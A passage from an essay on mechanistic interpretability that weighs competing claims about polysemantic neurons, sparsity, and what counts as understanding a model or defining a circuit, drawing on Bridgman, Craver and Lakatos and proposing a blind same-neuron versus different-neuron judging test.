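| Llama-3.1-8B, Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent could reflect better models, better tools or a more generous standard, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. Cammarata's figure depends, for example, on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing, but he thinks it's more important to ask why things share a neuron. Tigges and colleagues go further and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. Even so, they conclude that some neurons really are polysemantic.

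The word "sparse" causes a similar difficulty. inneratom-ai measured the share of its neurons that a Gemma 3 model needs on each token, which fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Computation is therefore more concentrated in larger models, but there are more neurons to explain for each prediction. Both measurements are correct, and the choice between them depends on what the explanation is for.

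Critics of the essay also ask what it would mean to understand a model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers have worked out less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

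Part of this gap comes from different meanings of "understand". Earlier in the year, *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) had released a set of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest that Hilton's group believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The group had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. Cammarata wants a good description of each neuron, while Hilton wants an account that leaves almost nothing in the model unexplained. Both can be right about the same network, since a description of every neuron need not explain how thousands of them combine. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represent related concepts, but that making the model get the fact wrong generally requires changing many of them.

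*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), raises a mostly empirical objection. Interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody has anticipated, so descriptions should also work on unusual text, such as gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. Even a perfectly accurate description, such as "fires on text about Colorado", might fail this second requirement on ordinary text. Researchers could measure whether a description meets both requirements without deciding how many functions a neuron has.

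### Predictions that depend on what a circuit is

A theory's predictions can depend on what "circuit" means. The forum question *What is a circuit?* contrasts the usual sense, a part of the network that carries out a particular computation, with a sequence of operations on features, where features are the basic units.

CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with a theory in which training acts on circuits somewhat as natural selection acts on organisms. Circuits that lower the loss survive, and others disappear. The author originally planned to adopt this theory and define "circuit" afterwards. But the predictions varied greatly with what circuits are and what counts as their environment, and the obvious choices didn't seem consistent with one another. The essay concludes that these definitions, which had looked like details, were the real problem,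 and that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a neural network consists of.

The induction circuit illustrates the point. Suppose a model's training data stops including repeated text, so that copying no longer lowers the loss. If the circuit is the set of heads that perform induction, and selection acts on the whole set, both the induction heads and the previous-token heads should fade. If selection acts on each operation separately, a previous-token head could survive because other computations also need to know which token came before. An induction head is useful only if an earlier head supplies information about the previous token, so whether it survives depends on the rest of the network as well as on the data.

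CarolusRenniusVitellius proposes working backwards from the idea that the parts of a circuit "live together, die together". Researchers would look for whatever training preserves or removes as a group, and call that a circuit. This resembles defining structure by common responses, except that the response is survival during training rather than a small change in loss. The essay presents this only as an incomplete sketch, but it shows how a vague term can lead to a definition when someone tries to derive predictions from it.

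### Definitions that researchers expect to revise

Researchers without a formal theory of structure can still adopt a *working definition*, which a measurement makes precise for now and later evidence may change. The random-token test for induction heads is one example. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) similarly turns the common idea of a circuit into statistical tests of whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Circuits that programmers had built into models by hand met these criteria, while circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The hand-built circuits also test the definition itself, because if they had failed, the criteria would probably have been wrong.

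Méloux and colleagues' remedy for dead salmon would make such definitions more careful. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and compare it with specific alternatives. Saying that a circuit "explains" a behaviour would then mean that it does better than rival explanations named in advance.

This approach risks mistaking the measurement for the thing measured. A working definition has to leave room for discovering cases its test misses, so the test should count as evidence about a mechanism, not as the meaning of the term. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued the opposite in 1927, claiming that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. On his view, the test on random tokens and a test for copying whole words define two unrelated concepts, and it makes no sense to ask whether either test misses some induction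 heads. But researchers do ask this, and they learned something when they found heads that copy whole words.

Philosophers of science such as Carl Craver also hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon. The parts of the heart that matter for pumping blood aren't exactly those that matter for the sounds it makes. A working definition of a circuit should therefore begin with the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. Two circuits can then share an attention head without either being wrong. Iwan Williams and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), argue that philosophers should work continually with interpretability researchers to clarify such concepts. Continual collaboration suits a definition that changes as research proceeds, but it doesn't settle when a change is justified.

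*Toy Models of Superposition* refers readers to the philosopher Imre Lakatos on the value of rethinking definitions. His main example is the rule that, for any ordinary solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender of the rule can declare that a hollow cube isn't a proper solid. Lakatos called this "monster-barring", because it saves the rule without teaching us anything. Or the defender can find the step in the proof that fails for hollow solids, and learn which solids the rule covers and why.

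In the debate about neurons, changing what counts as one job could be monster-barring. A determined reader can connect almost any two topics through enough intermediate steps, and so could explain away every counterexample as "related offshoots". The prediction about the order in which a neuron acquires its meanings is a partial safeguard, since it can fail. A working definition could be another. Researchers would fix the threshold for strong activations in advance, show judges pairs of texts without saying which neurons they came from, and ask whether the texts have something in common. In half of the pairs, both texts would come from the same neuron, and in the other half they would come from different neurons. If judges found a connection in 90 per cent of the same-neuron pairs, that result would mean very little if they also found one in 85 per cent of the different-neuron pairs, but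 it would be hard to dismiss if they found one in only 10 per cent. Nobody has published this comparison yet, though inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure.
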